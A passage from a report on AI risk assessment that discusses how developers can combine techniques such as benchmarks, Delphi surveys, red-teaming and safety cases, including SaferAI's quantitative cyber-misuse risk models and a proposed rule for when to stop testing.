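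The same study suggests a way to judge whether a technique is worth its cost when nobody can measure its effect. The reviewers cost $7,806 a month. By September, the company was receiving 428 fewer complaints about interviews each month than if those complaints had kept pace with complaints about technical problems. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, the reviews pay for themselves if they caused at least 18% of that reduction. At $25 per complaint, they must have caused at least 73%. A frontier developer could similarly ask what share of a reduction in risk a technique would have to account for to justify its cost, and let engineers judge whether that is plausible.

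Value of information has two weaknesses as a guide. It depends on a value judgement, because somebody has to decide how many attacks on hospitals are as bad as a restricted release. It also undervalues techniques for finding unknown hazards, such as what-if sessions, because nobody can list their possible results beforehand. A developer could judge the value of these techniques by how often earlier sessions changed a decision. If it has no such record, it should still reserve some time for them, because a calculation that includes only known hazards will always rank another test of a known hazard higher.

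### How SaferAI links techniques

Developers can also use information from one technique in another. The most detailed example for AI comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Ziosi and colleagues describe this framework.

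| Step | Techniques | What the step uses |
|---|---|---|
| Choose scenarios | Taxonomies of attackers, targets and methods | Historical data and expert advice |
| Break each attack into stages | A method similar to fault tree analysis | The scenarios |
| Estimate the damage without AI | Case studies, attack statistics and expert review | The stages |
| Choose measures of AI skill | Two cybersecurity benchmarks | The skills that the stages require |
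| Estimate the effect of AI | A modified Delphi survey, or simulated experts | The damage estimates and the benchmark tasks |
| Calculate the total | Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation | All the estimates |

Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. The stages of an attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics.

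To connect test scores to risk, the survey's researchers asked experts to imagine an AI that could solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty, and to estimate each factor if attackers had it. Experts have to supply this link because there is very little data on it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper on the approach, expresses the hope that tests and user trials will one day inform risk models more directly.

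Expert time was the main constraint. For one risk model, of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine experts each had to make 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method, says that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. For the other eight risk models, the researchers asked a language model to answer as five invented cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

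In seven of the nine models, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and the AI systems behind them are now a year old. The method will stay useful for longer because it shows how a developer can satisfy the fourth premise. Benchmark scores, incident reports and expert judgements don't share a unit, but each can help estimate a factor in the same calculation.

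The calculation can also help developers choose a technique. The methodology paper recommends spending effort on whatever could most change the uncertainty about the risk, and developers can use a model with explicit ranges to identify that factor. In the cyber models, however, all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so the analysis did not identify one obvious next test.

### Why a chain is not a set of independent checks

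A developer that followed SaferAI's method would use taxonomies, benchmarks, a Delphi survey and a simulation, but each step builds on earlier ones, so an early error affects everything after it. The researchers favoured scenarios that have been common in the past, so an entirely new kind of attack would probably not be among the nine scenarios, and the experts, benchmarks and simulation cannot add it later.

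The benchmarks are another shared input. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people into giving access), yet the researchers had to use them for attacks that rely on it. If a misleading benchmark causes experts to set all four factors 1.5 times too high, the total will be 1.5⁴, or about five times, too high. If each factor were instead equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low, independently of the others, the total would be that far too high only one time in 16. A simulation with a million runs would not reveal the difference, because it takes the estimates as given.

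Simulated experts raise a similar problem, because five experts simulated by one language model may be closer to one opinion than to five. In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' did. Their estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimate of AI's effect on total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one.

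Using models from several companies might not help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, and that newer models agreed more closely, whereas human experts do not converge. Estimating existential risk is different from estimating how many criminals will attack a hospital, but the finding suggests that agreement among language models is weak evidence that they are right.

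A real check has to come from outside the chain. The methodology paper suggests that analysts review a model's estimates if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly figures show no effect. The researchers also tested one link directly by giving a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that he could spot planted errors, but a plausible error shared by everyone in the field would be harder to notice.

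### Objections to using many techniques

A developer that divides its time among many techniques may do all of them badly. Suppose a red team with four weeks has an 80% chance of finding a way past the filter, but a team with one week has only a 20% chance because it spends most of that week learning the system. The chance that at least one of four separate one-week teams succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so one thorough exercise is better in such cases.

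*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of a company that tests AI models, argues that a single excellent evaluation rarely supports a meaningful conclusion and that a large number of poor ones is usually no more informative. A developer can therefore set a minimum effort for each technique and drop any that it cannot do properly. In the example with ten hazards, a half-finished STPA might find nothing, so it should not count as half the coverage of a complete one.

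They also recommend some deliberate overlap, because chance may cause a capable model to fail a test or a weak one to pass. Near-duplicate tests are therefore useful when chance errors are the main worry. The developer should save them for the few results that most affect the decision.

A long list of completed techniques can make managers more confident than the evidence justifies. In the example, the developer finds nine hazards with suite A, suite A2 and STPA. Hazards 4 to 9 each turned up in only one technique, which may mean that there are more to find, but the developer may feel that it has nearly finished. To counter this, a developer can report how many hazards only one technique found, which inputs several techniques shared, and which questions no technique answered.

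More results are also harder to interpret together. *From More to Better* (2026) makes this point about evaluations of AI products, and argues that each evaluation should have a clear role in decisions. Some should be able to block a launch, while others only help engineers find and fix weaknesses. If a developer cannot name a role for a technique, that is a good reason to leave it out.

Using more techniques gives a developer more chances to find a result that supports what it wants to do. If each of five independent tests passes a dangerous model 20% of the time, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A developer that publishes only the passing results will appear to have assessed the model carefully.

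The opposite rule, under which any failure blocks the release, can block too many safe models. If each test independently fails a safe model 5% of the time, five tests will block 23% of safe models, and staff will be tempted to explain failures away. Either way, the number of tests matters less than the rule for combining them, and the developer should write that rule before it sees any results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state, in a report or in advance, which outcomes would trigger which actions. Gekker and colleagues similarly want people to agree on thresholds while they design a test, because disputes do much more damage once the results are in.

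Different techniques will sometimes give conflicting answers, and using only one would hide the conflict without resolving it. At the interviewing company, reviewers' overall score for a test version fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while their scores on a detailed checklist barely changed. With only the checklist, the company would have seen almost nothing wrong. Averaging the overall score with the nine checklist scores would also have hidden most of the fall.

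Disagreement can also come from differences between raters. Two of the company's reviewers differed by 0.79 standard deviations when they scored the same batches of interviews, and when the stricter one joined, a real improvement no longer showed in the raw scores. The developer should rule out rater differences before looking for a deeper explanation.

In the hospital case, the developer could agree on these rules before testing starts:

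- If red teamers get past the filter and a benchmark suggests that nobody can, the red teamers' result stands, because one success disproves the claim.
- If the model does well on intrusion tasks and a user trial finds little benefit, the developer assumes that the model helps attackers unless the trial was large enough to rule out substantial help.
- If experts' estimates of the number of attackers differ by more than a factor of three, the release decision uses the highest one.
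- If no rule covers a conflict, someone outside the product team decides and writes down the reason.

The third rule would have mattered in the Delphi survey, where the final estimates ran from 180 to 800 attackers. These rules all lean towards caution, so they will sometimes delay a harmless model. A rule may turn out to be foolish, for example if the red teamers attacked an outdated version of the filter. The developer can then change it, but should report what the original rule would have led to.

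### Whether a safety case can hold the set together

A safety case is an obvious place to bring the results together, since it can include any kind of evidence. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes risk models and safety cases as complementary. A risk model's output could support a claim such as "all key hazards have been identified and estimated".

A safety case starts from a conclusion and includes what is needed to support it, whereas risk modelling is meant to map every way harm could happen. The argument in a safety case can look complete even if everyone has missed a hazard. A safety case can therefore organise the results of a set of techniques, but it is a poor way to choose the set or to show that the set is broad enough.

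Small doubts about separate claims also add up, as in the earlier example with five claims. A long argument therefore needs near-certainty in each claim, which few techniques for assessing AI risk can justify.

A developer that uses a safety case to combine results from several techniques can improve it in two ways. For each claim, it can list the inputs that the supporting techniques share, such as an automated grader or a panel of experts. It can also ask a separate team to write the strongest case against release from the same results, because that team has an incentive to cite results that the safety case omits.

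### A stopping rule

A developer could reasonably stop adding techniques when it meets all of these conditions:

- At least one technique, done with the minimum effort, has addressed each of the five functions, from what could go wrong to whether the risk is acceptable.
- For each result that could reverse the decision by itself, a second technique with different inputs has checked it.
- For every remaining technique that the developer could afford, no realistic result would change the decision, or the change would be worth less than the technique costs.
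- The most recent search for new hazards, by people who had not taken part before, found nothing that would change the decision.

The last condition needs some idea of how good the searches are. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that it has overlooked a hazard serious enough to change its decision, and that each new team would find such a hazard half the time. After one search that finds nothing, the chance falls to

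(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 25%.

If the chance that a hazard remains is 25% after one empty search, it falls to 14% after a second and 8% after a third, provided each team has an independent chance of finding the hazard. If every team works from the same diagram and the hazard lies outside it, the chance stays at 25% after the later searches. The developer should therefore change the diagram as well as the people before counting another empty search as progress.

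Nobody has tested these proposed conditions on a real release. They also allow developers to stop at different points, since a company that gives more weight to avoiding delay will find fewer techniques worth using. If developers published how much weight they give to delay, outsiders could at least dispute it.

If the release date arrives before the developer has met the conditions for stopping, it should choose the release option that depends least on the missing result. For example, a developer that has not tested its filter can still release the model to vetted customers, as long as it has tested the vetting.

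Stopping is also temporary, because evidence goes out of date. For the interviewing agent, Zhang and Esposito estimated that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the company could no longer tell whether the agent had changed as much as it did after its largest update. This estimate is very uncertain (the range is 1 to 21 weeks) and applies to one product. A frontier developer would have to estimate its own interval, and start again sooner if it changes the model, gives it new tools or learns of an incident that it had not anticipated with any of its techniques.
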